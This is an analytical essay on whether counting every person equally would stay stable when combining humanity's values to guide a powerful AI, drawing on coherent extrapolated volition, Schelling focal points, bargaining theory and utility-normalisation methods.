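# Would equal weighting of persons be stable in collective AI value aggregation?

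## The question: how much should each person's values count, and would the answer last?

Value aggregation means combining many people's values or preferences into one guide for how an artificial intelligence (AI) acts. People want different things, so anyone who builds a system for more than one person has to settle, openly or by default, each person's weight, the number that sets how much their preferences count in the combined result. Under equal weighting of persons, every individual who counts at all gets the same weight, whatever their wealth, skill, contribution or country. Some proposals for very powerful AI adopt this rule, partly on moral grounds and partly because their defenders expect that people could agree on it without conflict.

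AI developers already face a modest version of the problem. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, publishes a Model Spec describing how its models should behave. According to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), any employee may comment on the text or propose changes, and a group of staff from several departments approves the final wording. The Spec contains hard rules that neither developers nor users can override, and a larger set of defaults that they can. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a survey of about 1,000 people in 19 countries, who ranked four possible answers to prompts on which reasonable people might disagree. An AI model applying the existing Spec ranked the same answers, and its rankings agreed with theirs about 80% of the time. Staff drafted changes to the Spec based on some of the disagreements, then adopted some, deferred others and set the rest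 aside.

OpenAI's survey gave some people's values more weight than others', whether or not anyone chose the weights. About a third of the participants lived in the United States, which has roughly 4% of the world's people. If every participant's ranking counted the same, the average American had about eight times the weight of the average person worldwide. People who could not read English had none, because the survey required it. The staff who approved the changes made the final decision. OpenAI acknowledged the skew and called the survey an early-stage experiment, so this is not a criticism of it.

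Huang, Siddarth and colleagues (2024), in *Collective Constitutional AI*, also ask whose preferences should guide fine-tuning, the further training that shapes a language model's behaviour. Frazier (2026), in *Who Writes the AI Constitution?*, regards the documents that set models' values as the point of highest leverage in AI alignment, and warns that any law regulating their contents would raise First Amendment problems. OpenAI's latest Model Spec, introduced in October 2026 in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, has five underlying values, including "faithfulness to human intent". When a chatbot serves one user at a time, it is usually clear whose intent this means, but a system acting for everybody would need a rule for when people's intentions conflict.

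### Weights in a sum

The simplest such rule is a weighted sum:

W = w1·u1 + w2·u2 + ... + wn·un

Here u1 is a number for how strongly the first person favours some option, w1 is that person's weight, n is the number of people who count, and W is the option's total score. The AI calculates W for each option and chooses the one with the highest score. The u's can be collected from real people. In work that grew out of its survey, OpenAI asked participants to rate possible features of a response from −10 to 10, where the sign showed whether the model should include or avoid the feature and the size showed how much the participant cared.

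Suppose an AI must turn a valley into either a forest or a reservoir, based on the ratings of two people, Ann and Ben. Ann rates the forest 10 and the reservoir 4. Ben rates the forest 2 and the reservoir 7. With weights of one half each, the forest scores 6 and the reservoir 5.5, so the AI chooses the forest. If Ann's weight is 0.4 and Ben's is 0.6, the forest scores 5.2 and the reservoir 5.8, so the AI chooses the reservoir, even though neither person's ratings have changed. Ann prefers the forest by 6 points and Ben prefers the reservoir by 5, so the forest wins exactly when 6 times Ann's weight exceeds 5 times Ben's, i.e., when Ann has more than five elevenths (about 45%) of the total weight.

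Ben could get the same result without changing the weights. If he doubled all his ratings, to 4 and 14, the reservoir would win by 9 to 7 at equal weights. Equal weighting therefore means little until someone has rescaled everyone's preference strengths to a common range, a step called normalisation.

### Coherent extrapolated volition

The best-known proposal for a superintelligence (an AI far more capable than any human) that would serve everyone is coherent extrapolated volition, or CEV. Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, defines it as "our wish if we knew more, thought faster" and were more the people we wished we were. He gives the example of Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A, not knowing it is in box B. To help Fred, one has to work out what he would have asked for had he known, rather than hand him box A. A CEV system would do something like this for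 all existing humans, on every subject, allowing for how people would influence one another as they learned, and would act where the resulting wishes agreed. For example, Arbital's reference page *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* says that the AI should prevent people from being turned into paperclips, because nearly everyone would still want that, but should let people choose their own pizza toppings, because their preferences would still differ.

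Weights thus matter in CEV much as they do in a weighted sum, though CEV is not quite one. It also differs from a majority vote, since Yudkowsky allows that a strong, clear preference of 10% of humanity might counter a slight and muddled preference of 60%. In the formula, if 60 people each favour an option by 1 point and 10 people each oppose it by 7, the opponents win by 70 to 60 with every weight equal. Arbital has the AI extrapolate everyone "with equal weight", and defends "the people who are still alive" as a simple boundary those people could agree on.

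### Focal points and disagreement points

That defence borrows an idea from the study of bargaining. Two people can have $100 if they can divide it without talking. Each writes down a claim. If the claims add up to $100 or less, both get what they claimed; otherwise, both get nothing. The economist Thomas Schelling reports in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1980) that he tried this on 40 people, and 36 of them claimed $50. Two others claimed $49 and $49.99.

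Self-interest alone does not pick out $50. The best claim against a partner who claims $30 is $70, and in every pair of claims that adds up to exactly $100, each claim is the best response to the other. People settle on the even split because each expects the other to find it obvious, and expects the other to expect that too. An option that people converge on this way is called a focal point, or Schelling point.

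Which split seems obvious depends on the information the parties have. In another of Schelling's problems, two people with incomes of $100 and $150 a year must share a tax bill of $25, again without talking, and each pays the full $25 if their offers total less than that. This is equivalent to the first game, with a refund of $25 to divide. Yet 7 of the 10 people with the lower income and 5 of the 6 with the higher one chose $10 and $15, in proportion to income, rather than $12.50 each. The samples are tiny, and Schelling called his respondents "unscientific". Still, mentioning the incomes seems to have been enough to move the focal point away from equality. Parties bargaining over an AI could mention many other figures, such as the population of their country or the money they had put in.

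The disagreement point is what each party gets if they reach no agreement. In the $100 game it is zero for both, so neither player has anything to threaten the other with. John Nash's theory of bargaining, as the lecture notes *Behavioural Economics* present it, takes the disagreement point as given. A bargain over a superintelligence has no given disagreement point. If talks failed, a government with a leading AI project and a government with none would face very different futures, and they might not agree on what those futures would be.

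A scheme that looks equal can be undermined by a badly chosen disagreement point, the outcome that follows if negotiations fail. An Arbital page discusses a model by the philosopher Nick Bostrom in which the parties negotiate as if in a parliament and, if they fail to agree, one of them becomes dictator, each with the same chance. Thomas Cederborg objected with an example in which 1% of people sincerely want to create a hell for everybody else, and that hell is 100 times as bad as heaven is good. Even if all the others would use the dictatorship to make a heaven for everyone, their expected result from failed talks is 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 100, or −0.01, slightly worse than getting nothing. They would do better to give the 1% all resources in return for a promise to do no harm. Yudkowsky accepted the objection in a 2023 note on the page.

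### Four rival principles

Equal weighting of persons is one way to distribute influence, and there are several others, all in use somewhere. Population weighting gives a state or group votes in proportion to its population. Member equality gives each state or group the same vote, whatever its size. Stake weighting favours those who contribute more or have more to gain or lose. Merit weighting favours those considered more knowledgeable or competent.

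How much each person counts depends heavily on the weighting rule. Suppose two countries build an AI together. One has 9 million people and pays 30% of the cost, and the other has 1 million and pays 70%. Weighting by population splits the votes 90 to 10, so every citizen counts equally. Giving each country an equal vote splits them 50 to 50, so a citizen of the small country counts nine times as much as a citizen of the large one. Weighting by financial contribution splits them 30 to 70, which raises the ratio to 21. Weighting by merit gives no figure until the countries agree on a test and on who marks it, which may be the harder negotiation.

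Population weighting comes closest to equal weighting of persons, but the two can differ. If a delegation casts all of its country's votes one way, those votes don't reflect the views of people at home who disagreed.

A commenter on the Arbital page also suggests weighting people by their present influence in the world, or giving equal weight to all humans who have ever lived or to every creature whose wishes an AI could plausibly extrapolate. The commenter doubts that any candidate, including equal weight for the living, is a strong focal point. Several of these proposals change who has standing, meaning who counts at all, which is a question that comes before how much each one counts. Principles can also be mixed. One version of CEV on the same page counts everyone equally in the main calculation, then lets the project's contributors, weighted by their contribution, accept or reject the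 result.

### Fair and stable

Writers on equal weighting tend to treat whether it is fair and whether it would be stable as one question. Arbital, for instance, describes the programmers as hoping both to treat everyone fairly and to avoid provoking "slap-fights" about who rules the world, as though one design would naturally do both. It might, but judging fairness takes a moral argument, while judging stability means predicting what people with power will accept and what they will do afterwards.

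An arrangement can be stable without being fair. In one of Schelling's games, players A and B each choose heads or tails. They win $5 between them if their choices match, and nothing if they don't. Matching on heads gives A the larger share, $3 to B's $2, and matching on tails reverses the shares. Heads is no fairer than tails, yet 15 of the 22 people in B's position chose heads and accepted the smaller prize because they expected A to choose it, as 16 of the 22 people in A's position did. In another game, two parachutists had to find each other, and only one knew where the other was. Almost everyone in the better-informed position gave in and walked the whole distance.

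Later experiments suggest that such conventions are weaker than Schelling thought. Isoni, Sugden and Zheng (2020), in *Focal Points in Experimental Bargaining Games*, review a study by Crawford and colleagues in which players tried to match on one of two options labelled X and Y. When both options paid everyone the same, 76% of players chose X. When the options differed in which player got $6 and which got $5, only 48% did. An arbitrary convention can lead people to coordinate on an unequal result, but they seem much less likely to follow it when doing so costs one of them money.

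A fair arrangement could also fail. An investor who paid for half of an AI project might sincerely agree that everyone's wishes matter equally, and still refuse to launch a system that gives their own wishes one part in eight billion of the weight.

The two questions are related, since believing that a division is unfair can lead people to reject it. This makes the evidence harder to interpret. Isoni and colleagues point out that people may split money evenly because the even split is focal, but also because they dislike unequal outcomes, would feel guilty about taking more, or are following a social norm. Some of these motives may last longer than others. A player who shares equally out of conviction will presumably continue after someone mentions the incomes, whereas a player who was only guessing what the other would do may not.

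Stability has three parts. The first is acceptance at the start. Everyone able to block the arrangement must prefer it to their disagreement point, or at least see nothing better that the others would also accept. The second is resistance to amendment. A weighting that all sides accept is of little use if a coalition can later rewrite it, and the temptation to do so may be strong. In a thought experiment on Arbital, ancient Greeks build a CEV system, look at its output before switching it on, and are horrified to find no glorious deaths in battle. They would want to override it. In Yudkowsky's original design, the process that extrapolates people's wishes may also rewrite or replace itself if those wishes call for it.

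The last part is surviving shifts in numbers and power. Under equal weighting, a group's total weight is its headcount, so a group that grows from 40% to 55% of the people who count gains a majority of the weight without any change to the rules. Power can also shift while headcounts stay the same, leaving a party with far more strength outside the arrangement than weight inside it. Game theory has formal tests for some of these failures, but all three parts can be checked in plain terms against real cases.

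### What would count as evidence

Nobody has yet bargained over the values of a superintelligence, so there is no direct test. OpenAI's survey covered a similar subject but involved no bargaining. Participants could not block the Spec and had no alternative to fall back on, and the company did not ask them whether the final proposals matched what they had meant.

Indirect evidence has to come from how people divide other things, such as money and voting power. In laboratory experiments, researchers can change one feature at a time, such as who earned the money or who can walk away, but most of these experiments involve strangers and small sums. Federations, international organisations, electorates and companies have fought over voting weights for much higher stakes, in some cases for centuries, but their disputes differ in several ways at once, which makes it hard to isolate a cause. Equal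 weighting would look more stable if parties strong enough to refuse it had accepted it anyway and kept to it after it began to work against them. Evidence against its stability would include equal shares regularly being abandoned once differences in contribution or power became clear, or lasting only where someone was ready to enforce them.

Even good evidence of this kind may apply poorly to a superintelligence. A state can leave a federation, and shareholders can change a company's rules, but once a superintelligence is running, it may be impossible for anyone to leave the arrangement or change its rules. Later shifts in power would then matter much less than they do for ordinary institutions. The parties would probably bargain much harder over the weights before launch, knowing that they would get no second chance.

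## The argument that equal weighting prevents a fight, and the case against it

Yudkowsky's case for equal weights is largely about the time before anyone launches a superintelligence. Many people could help or hinder its construction, and each has some reason to want it to follow their own values. If they cannot agree on how to divide influence over it, they may race to build it first or try to stop one another. On Arbital, he argues that they are most likely to agree on extrapolating the values of everyone alive and weighting them equally. He makes claims about procedures, persuasion and where to draw the boundary, and he predicts what would happen if anyone asked for more.

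### Agreeing before the answer is known

People who disagree about an answer can still agree on how to find it. Arbital gives the example of two scientists who disagree about the mass of an electron. One believes it is 9.1 × 10⁻²⁸ grams, and the other believes it is a million times smaller. Neither would let the other program an AI with a number they thought was wrong, and both would reject a figure halfway between. But they might agree to let the AI work out the mass from the evidence. This is easier before the AI has produced an answer, because afterwards one of them would know they had lost.

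CEV is meant to allow the same kind of agreement about values. Yudkowsky thinks the first powerful AI should do a limited task that removes the immediate danger, and he does not recommend CEV for that system. He suggests that people could agree now to implement CEV afterward, with commitments or checks to hold whoever runs the later project to that agreement.

The two scientists each expect to be proved right, so neither expects to lose anything from the procedure. People who believe that better information would lead almost everyone to share their values are in the same position, and equal weighting should suit them. But Yudkowsky thinks it unlikely that all humans share the same underlying moral questions, and anyone who expects lasting disagreement has to ask how much their wishes will count. They can work that out before the AI has computed anything. A government whose citizens make up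 4% of humanity knows that equal weighting gives them 4% of the weight.

### Why nobody can ask for more

Suppose Alice wants the AI to follow her extrapolated wishes, Bob wants it to follow his, and each needs the support of Carol, Dennis and Evelyn. Alice could say that her values are morally better. This would persuade the other three only if they expected her extrapolated wishes to be closer to theirs than Bob's are, and even then they would do better to have their own wishes included. Bob faces the same problem. Arbital concludes that all five should agree on "the obvious Schelling point" of extrapolating everyone's wishes.

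The argument works against a moral claim to special treatment, but Alice could also seek more influence in ways that don't require anyone to think well of her values. She could invite Carol and Dennis to shut out the other two, so that each of the three gets a third of the influence instead of a fifth. She could also mention that she owns the computers.

Yudkowsky also wants the boundary to be simple and to include everyone who takes part in the current political process. He leaves out dead people and nonhuman animals partly because they cannot protest or withdraw their support. Yet he includes young children and tribes that have never heard of AI, who cannot do so either. He says that ignoring powerless living people seems worse than ignoring powerless dead people, that the living will be present in the future, that their relatives might take offence, and that including them keeps the boundary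 simple. These are mostly good reasons, but only the one about relatives has much to do with preventing a fight. If people counted because they could cause trouble, those who could cause more trouble would presumably count for more.

Yudkowsky predicts that unequal weighting would start a struggle when he discusses people who want a cause built in from the start. He would have them spend their own share of influence on it, since the programmers have no particular reason to listen to them rather than to anyone else. If one group got extra weight, every other group could ask for the same. This is plausible, but he offers no evidence that people who already have more than an equal share would stop asking for extra weight.

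### Five obvious weightings

The Arbital commenter doubted that equal weight for the living is a strong focal point, writing that people without a moral argument "can surely have an argument", and gave one to each of the same five characters. Alice wants everyone alive to count equally. Bob would also count every creature an AI could extrapolate. Carol, who is rich, wants weight to follow current influence. Dennis would also count the dead, and Evelyn, who has many children, would count the people who would have existed in future generations.

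People might be able to argue for an alternative without converging on it. Players in Schelling's $100 game could easily have thought of reasons they deserved $60, but nearly all of them claimed $50. Alice's rule also needs less information than most of the others. A census would nearly suffice, whereas Evelyn's rule needs a forecast of people who do not yet exist and Bob's needs a theory of which creatures have wishes.

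Carol's proposal is a more serious rival, because people keep their current influence if nobody agrees on anything. To illustrate this, the commenter imagined becoming dictator of the world and wanting to behave decently. The commenter could redistribute all resources equally among living people or do nothing, and thought that people could justifiably object to both.

The commenter also wrote that if the point of equal weighting is to get people to cooperate, the default approach would be to give each individual enough influence that they have no incentive to defect. Equal weighting instead takes influence away from almost every researcher, investor and regulator. Suppose that 1,000 people can determine whether an AI project succeeds, and that each has a thousandth of the say over it. Equal weighting would leave each of them with about one eight-billionth, or 8 million times less. Billions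 of other people would gain influence, but few of them could do much to help or stop the project.

The commenter's own rule would be hard to apply. To know how much influence would keep an investor in the project, the others have to estimate what the investor would get by leaving, which the investor has good reason to exaggerate. The powerful would more readily accept a weighting matched to people's power if they could work out what it was, but equal weighting is easier to identify.

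Even if a superintelligence created enormous wealth, people's wishes would still conflict, because many people care about what others do with their shares. The commenter accepted that with so much wealth, the shares would hardly matter to people who just want happy, normal lives. The Milky Way has at least 100 billion stars, or about a dozen for every person alive. But someone who wants slavery abolished everywhere would not be satisfied with a dozen stars where it was illegal.

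### A vote for the contributors

Yudkowsky told the commenter he doubted his answer would satisfy them, and pointed to sections he had added to the page. In one, on what he calls the "selfish bastards" problem, he gives the people behind the project a limited say. In his example, Fred is paying Grace to work on a CEV system, and Evelyn has decided not to oppose it. They worry that 90% of humanity, even after extrapolation, would endorse a world where people could create artificial persons and hurt them, and would want this strongly enough to outweigh the minority's objections.

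In that case, Yudkowsky argues, the usual reasons for sharing control no longer apply. Being fair to the 90% would mean being unfair to the artificial persons. The 90% were not supporting the project, so they have no support to withdraw. Nor can Fred and Grace defer to a wiser process, since by their own standards this one is not wiser. He suggests the following procedure:

1. The AI extrapolates everyone on Earth with equal weight. It deletes any worry that these extrapolated people have about the coming check, so that the check does not influence what they want.
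2. It then extrapolates only the contributors, weighted by their contribution. They can accept or reject the first result but cannot amend it.
3. If they accept, the AI acts on the result.
4. If they reject it, the AI extrapolates everyone again, this time leaving out the parts of people's decision-making that would disregard others if they had unchecked power.
5. The contributors vote on this fallback too. If they accept it, the AI acts on it. If not, the AI shuts down safely, and people rethink the plan or follow a course they agreed on beforehand.

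The voters here are extrapolations of the contributors, because real contributors who saw the result might be tempted to override it for their own benefit. The AI also removes strategic motives from the vote, so the voters cannot reject a result in order to get a fallback they prefer or a chance to rebuild the AI after a shutdown. They judge only whether the result is too horrible to allow.

Yudkowsky sees a kind of poetic justice in the fallback, because people who complain about losing the part of themselves that would ignore everyone else are appealing to a principle that this part rejects. If someone says that fairness requires running the fallback whatever the contributors think, he has the contributors answer that "our own power may not be used against us".

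The contributors' vote brings back stake weighting, but only as a veto. A few contributors could block something that nine-tenths of humanity wanted, but they could not use the vote to get a larger share for themselves, as long as the AI removed their strategic motives as planned. Someone who paid for half the project would have no more influence over the details of the result than anyone else. The fallback departs from equality in a different way, because people who would ignore others lose part of their weight. This is a moral test, which makes it more like merit weighting than stake weighting.

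The veto is so narrow that it does little to answer the commenter. It may reassure an investor who fears slavery, but it offers nothing to one who objects to having one eight-billionth of the weight. The design will also be negotiated by real people who still have their strategic motives, and they may well ask why contributions should earn only a veto.

They would also have to agree on what a contribution is, which is the sort of argument equal weighting is meant to prevent. Arbital suggests some mix of what people did, what one could rationally have expected them to achieve, and how much they did out of what they could have done. If a billionaire gives $1 billion out of a fortune of $100 billion, and an engineer gives all $100,000 of her savings, the billionaire counts 10,000 times as much as the engineer when measured by the amount given, but only a hundredth as much when measured by the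 fraction given.

### Simple principles or a deal among the powerful

The same disagreement came up in 2025 on LessWrong, an online forum about AI and rationality, under a post called *Moral Alignment*, which proposes that AI should be a positive force for all sentient beings. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum, objected that a comment sympathising with this idea confused morality with game theory. He argued that everyone would ideally like an AI to follow their own values alone, and that they include other people because they need to coordinate with them, which makes humans "a natural coalition".

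A sceptic in the thread liked the idea of a bargain but thought it would probably give employees of AI companies and heads of state far more than an equal share of the weight. The sceptic offered this as a prediction and called the outcome unattractive.

Habryka favoured equal weights mainly to avoid a race to build the AI first. He thought any reasonable allocation was so much better than a fight over world domination that he did not want to quibble over the details. He expected people to find it harder to coordinate on a proposal as the options got more complicated, and to fight over the choice by racing. He also thought simple principles would be easier to audit, because anyone checking the deal would have to check the instructions given to the AI. He considered "one person one vote" surprisingly close to how people already govern themselves, so he thought extending it to the world would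 be a relatively small step.

The sceptic knew of no bargain that had given equal weight to the preferences of everyone in the world, and added that most democracies do not weight their own citizens' preferences equally. The sceptic expected a few powerful people, some of them representing nations, to negotiate an ad hoc division. Equal weighting seemed so implausible that the sceptic saw little point in discussing it as a practical solution.

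The harm from racing is a good reason to reach some agreement, but it does not favour an equal one. If a fight would leave everybody with almost nothing, the powerful should accept equal weights to avoid it, and for the same reason the weak should accept a hundredth of an equal share. Another participant asked whether anyone had made even a semi-rigorous case that racing would sacrifice the future.

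The argument then rests mostly on simplicity, and other rules are simple too. Two governments with the leading AI projects could agree to take half the control each. Auditors might find this easier to check than equal weighting, since they would not have to verify that the AI had really extrapolated the values of 8 billion people. An even split between the negotiating parties is also a focal point, and it can leave out nearly everyone.

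The sceptic's lack of precedents is weaker evidence than it may seem, because nobody has ever bargained over a single prize on behalf of the whole world. The point about democracies is more worrying for Habryka, who relied on them as a precedent. Another participant argued that liberal governments spread because countries gained an advantage by letting ordinary people's work and ideas flourish. If AI takes over most of that work, the advantage could disappear. In that case, equal votes depended on a kind of power that most people would soon lose.

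Another commenter pointed out that countries do not hold referendums on whether to fire nuclear weapons. Habryka replied that such decisions have to be made faster than a global vote allows, while choosing an AI's values should involve much less time pressure. Someone answered that countries do not hold referendums on their nuclear strike policies either. Lack of time does not explain this well, since governments can debate a policy long before they need to use it.

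One participant defended equal weighting as a slogan that everyone else can unite around, even if the powerful dislike it. On this account, if ancestor worshippers want to include the dead, longtermists want to include future people, and each group refuses to join without its favourite change, no coalition will form and the powerful will get their way. This seems the most promising use of the focal-point argument, but the coalition would need some means of pressure and would have to act before launch. Someone else in the thread guessed that the public would not hear about the negotiations until they were over. The first participant replied that AI companies are already aligning models, probably by the same process they would use for a superintelligence, and that people do hear about it.

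### Gains from sharing power

Avoiding a fight is the only reason considered so far for the powerful to accept smaller shares. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* (2026) suggests another, that sharing power widely can leave people better off by their own standards. Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to very advanced AI, defines a moral public good as something many people want to exist for moral reasons, such as less poverty in distant countries. Each person may care too little to pay for it alone.

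Suppose a million people each own a galaxy. They can fill it with simulations of themselves, which nobody else values, or with flourishing civilisations, which everybody values. Each person values a galaxy of their own simulations a thousand times as much as a galaxy of civilisations, so acting alone, they all choose simulations. If they all switch, each person gives up one galaxy of simulations and gets a million galaxies of civilisations, which together are worth a thousand times as much to them. With only 500 owners, switching would halve the value each person got, so none of them would want to do it.

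This partly answers the commenter's worry about people with preferences over the whole world, because when those people want the same thing, satisfying one satisfies the others.

The argument clearly supports giving many people a share, but it only loosely supports making the shares equal. Suppose an AI follows a weighted sum of the million people's preferences, with weights that add up to 1, and has one more galaxy to use. Filling it with simulations of one person raises the total by that person's weight. Filling it with civilisations gives everyone a thousandth as much satisfaction, which raises the total by one thousandth whatever the weights are. The AI therefore chooses civilisations as long as nobody has more than a thousandth of the weight. An equal share is a millionth, so some people could have hundreds of times as much weight as others without changing the result.

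What the argument requires, then, is a cap on the largest share, and the cap gets tighter as people care less about the shared good. Forethought works through a second example with 10 billion people and $100 trillion, in which each person values a dollar of simulations 5 billion times as much as a dollar of civilisations, and also needs some basic goods. The results are as follows:

| Who controls the money | Basic goods | Simulations | Civilisations |
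|---|---|---|---|
| One person | $400 | almost everything | $0 |
| 10 billion people with equal shares, acting separately | $4 trillion | $96 trillion | $0 |
| The same people, coordinating | $1 trillion | $0 | $99 trillion |

Here the cap on any one person's weight would be one five-billionth, or twice an equal share, so weights would have to be nearly equal. Forethought finds ratios of a few thousand or a few million quite plausible, and ratios as high as a few billion somewhat plausible. If the true ratio is a few thousand, perhaps 10,000 powerful people could share control and fund the shared good while the rest of humanity had no weight.

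These results also depend on people's preferences. Many people today seem to spend a fixed fraction of their money on moral causes, however much good each dollar does, and with preferences like these, spreading power would make no difference. Spreading power can even make things worse. If each person wants a certain amount for themselves before spending anything on others, a dictator has to meet that need once, while a billion powerful people have to meet it a billion times. Including more people also makes it more likely that one of them is reckless enough to destroy what the others value.

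The people sharing power also have to coordinate. In Forethought's example, each person would most like to keep making simulations while everyone else pays for civilisations. A contract that takes effect only if everybody signs will fail if one person refuses. If it needs only 90% to sign, each person can refuse and hope that enough others sign. Forethought therefore prefers governments that can tax people to pay for the goods they vote for. An AI acting on a weighted sum could also solve this problem, but only after people gave it control of their resources.

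Even people who like the shared good may prefer a smaller group. Suppose a nationalist values benefits to the nation 100 times as much as benefits that everyone wants. A deal with a billion fellow nationalists has a tenth as many partners as a deal with 10 billion people worldwide, but each dollar they spend is worth 100 times as much to the nationalist, so the smaller deal is ten times better for them. A large, like-minded group could have a reason to stay out of a worldwide arrangement with equal weights, even if it would gain from joining.

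## What counting people equally means in a formula

People who agree that everyone should count equally can still disagree about what an AI should do, because they may have different formulas in mind. Suppose A, B and C must choose one of three plans, X, Y and Z, and each rates the plans on a scale of their own. A and B both rate X at 10, Y at 8 and Z at 0. C rates X at 0, Y at 70 and Z at 100. The plan that wins depends on what the formula makes equal:

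| Rule | What is equal | X | Y | Z | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One vote each | Votes | 2 | 0 | 1 | X |
| Raw sum | Weights on the ratings as given | 20 | 86 | 100 | Z |
| Range-normalised sum | Distance from each person's worst plan to their best | 2 | 2.3 | 1 | Y |
| Nash product | Bargaining power | 0 | 4,480 | 0 | Y |

To compute the range-normalised sum, the AI rescales each person's ratings so that their worst plan gets 0 and their best gets 1, then adds them up. Y gets 0.8 from A, 0.8 from B and 0.7 from C. The Nash product, from John Nash's theory of bargaining, multiplies together each person's gain over their disagreement point. If everyone's disagreement point is zero, Y scores 8 × 8 × 70, while X and Z score 0 because each leaves somebody with no gain.

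A fifth rule gives everyone an equal share of the resources to use as they like. If the plans can be scaled down, A and B put their thirds into X, and C puts the last third into Z. Assuming a third of a plan is worth a third as much, A and B then get about 6.7 each and C gets about 33, which is less than each would have got from Y.

None of these rules depends on who is who. If A and C swapped ratings, the results would be the same.

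### One vote each

A majority vote takes no account of how much people care. Cederborg (2025), in *A problem shared by many different alignment targets*, imagines that 51% of humanity agree about everything and mildly want the AI to hurt the other 49% as much as possible. An AI that always chose the option that won every one-to-one vote would hurt them. A human government with the same voters would probably hold back, since persecuting half the population could start a civil war. A superintelligence might be able to do it without any risk to the majority.

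Sometimes no option beats all the others in a majority vote. Suppose one person ranks a forest above a reservoir and a reservoir above farmland. A second prefers the reservoir, then farmland, then the forest, and a third prefers farmland, then the forest, then the reservoir. The forest beats the reservoir, the reservoir beats farmland, and farmland beats the forest, each by two votes to one. *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence* (Baum, 2020) discusses this old paradox and notes that measuring how strongly people feel could resolve it, but that requires comparing the strength of different people's feelings.

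### Harsanyi's theorem

A theorem from Harsanyi (1955), *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, supports adding up strengths of preference but leaves the weights open. It concerns how a society should rank lotteries over a set of options. Karni and Weymark (2024), in *Impartiality and Relative Utilitarianism*, state a version with two main conditions. First, each person's ranking and society's ranking must obey the standard axioms of expected utility, which allow a lottery to be valued at the probability-weighted average of its prizes' values. The second condition, strong Pareto, says that if everyone finds one lottery at least as good as another, society must too, and if someone also strictly prefers it, so must society.

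Society's utility for any lottery must then be a positively weighted sum of people's utilities, plus a constant that doesn't affect the ranking. The proof also assumes that for each person there are two lotteries between which only that person has a preference. This ensures that only one set of weights fits a given social ranking once everyone's utility scale is fixed.

The Pareto condition applies only when nobody objects, so it doesn't determine how to resolve a conflict. In the example, let A and B each have a weight of 1 and C a weight of w. X scores 20, Y scores 16 + 70w, and Z scores 100w. X wins if w is below about 0.06, Y wins if it is between about 0.06 and 0.53, and Z wins if it is higher, and Harsanyi's conditions allow all three results.

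Setting w to 1 doesn't guarantee that people count equally, because the result depends on the scale they use, as with Ben's ratings of the valley. If A and B multiplied their ratings by ten, Y would win. Börgers and Choo (2017), in *Revealed Relative Utilitarianism*, add that the weights may depend on what people want. A planner could almost ignore people with bad taste, or give extra weight to people with unusual preferences to protect minorities, and still satisfy Harsanyi's conditions.

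### Rescaling by range

*Relative Utilitarianism* (Dhillon and Mertens, 1999) shows that the range-normalised sum is the only rule that satisfies a weakened version of the economist Kenneth Arrow's axioms for combining people's preferences. No rule short of dictatorship can satisfy all of Arrow's original axioms. One of them requires society's ranking of two options to depend only on how people rank those two. Dhillon and Mertens weakened this axiom, mainly by letting the intensity of people's preferences matter.

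Börgers and Choo derive the same formula more simply. They ask how a planner would trade one person's chance of getting their favourite option, rather than their least favourite, against another person's. They assume that this exchange rate depends only on the preferences of the two people involved, which rules out special protection for minorities. They also assume that the rate stays the same when people change their minds only about redundant options, those that everyone considers equivalent to some lottery over the rest. With enough options, this second assumption rules out penalties for bad taste. If the planner also treats everyone symmetrically, the exchange rate must be one to one. Börgers and Choo describe how a planner might choose and do not argue that a planner should choose this way.

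Karni and Weymark do make a moral argument. They measure strength of preference in probabilities. For example, if A finds Y as good as an 80% chance of X and a 20% chance of Z, A prefers X to Y by 20 percentage points. If C finds Y as good as a 70% chance of Z and a 30% chance of X, C prefers Y to X by 70 points. Under their impartiality axiom, society should be indifferent between two lotteries if two people have opposite preferences of equal strength and everyone else is indifferent. They acknowledge that this treats people as equally capable of well-being even if they are not.

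That is a substantial assumption. If Z is an operation that would save C's life, and X is a better car park for A and B, then C's bigger numbers may reflect a real difference in what is at stake, which rescaling would remove. But without rescaling, C could get the operation or anything else by writing down bigger numbers.

Range normalisation also makes the result depend on options that lose. Suppose someone adds a plan W, which C rates at 1,000 and the others rate at 0. C's ratings of Y and Z shrink to 0.07 and 0.1, and X wins. If instead A and B rate W at −90 and C rates it at 50, A and B each end up with nearly equal rescaled ratings for X, Y and Z, and Z wins. W loses in both cases, but whoever writes the list of options can change the winner by adding it, without changing anyone's weight.

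People can also change the result by lying. If A claimed to value Y at 4 rather than 8, Y's total would fall to 1.9 and X would win. According to *Intertheoretic utility comparison*, a post about research on these methods, every rescaling is vulnerable to lying and to irrelevant options unless it makes one person a dictator or sometimes overrides a unanimous preference. A CEV system would try to work out what people want instead of asking them, which would help with lying but not with irrelevant options.

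### Rescaling by variance

Owen Cotton-Barratt, William MacAskill and Toby Ord argue in *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* that range normalisation does not give everyone an "equal say". Their main example concerns moral theories rather than people. Sophie has 99% confidence in a version of utilitarianism whose worst possible outcome is ten billion lives of agony, and 1% confidence in a theory that absolutely forbids lying. A murderer comes to her door, and she can save her family by lying. Range normalisation makes the lie as bad on the second theory as ten billion lives of agony are on the first, so the second theory decides what she should do even though she has only 1% confidence in it. Similarly, a person who considers every option either perfect or intolerable would have more influence over most decisions than someone with more finely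 graded views, because the first person would use their full range and the second only a little of it.

They prefer to rescale everyone's ratings to have the same variance, which is the average squared distance from the person's mean rating. This makes little difference in the example, where Y scores 1.24, X scores 0.50 and Z scores −1.74. They give two formal definitions of equal say, and variance normalisation is the only method they find that follows from reasonable assumptions under both. They tentatively conclude that it is the best of the methods they consider.

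But variance depends on how one counts the options. If the list contained 20 almost identical versions of X, 20 of Y and one of Z, and each counted once, X would win. To avoid arbitrary counting, Cotton-Barratt and his colleagues weight each option by the decision-maker's initial probability of facing it. Humanity has no agreed set of such probabilities, so the parties would have to negotiate them too.

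Cederborg has a more serious objection. He imagines Bob, who gives the maximum rating to exactly one option and the minimum to everything else. Suppose there are N equally likely options. The standard deviation of Bob's ratings is about 1/√N of his range, so rescaling it to 1 puts his favourite option about √N above every other. For someone whose ratings are spread evenly from worst to best, the same rescaling puts the best option only about 3.5 above the worst. With a million options, Bob can outvote almost 290 such people even if they all rate his choice worst. With about 10²¹ options, he can outvote everyone on Earth.

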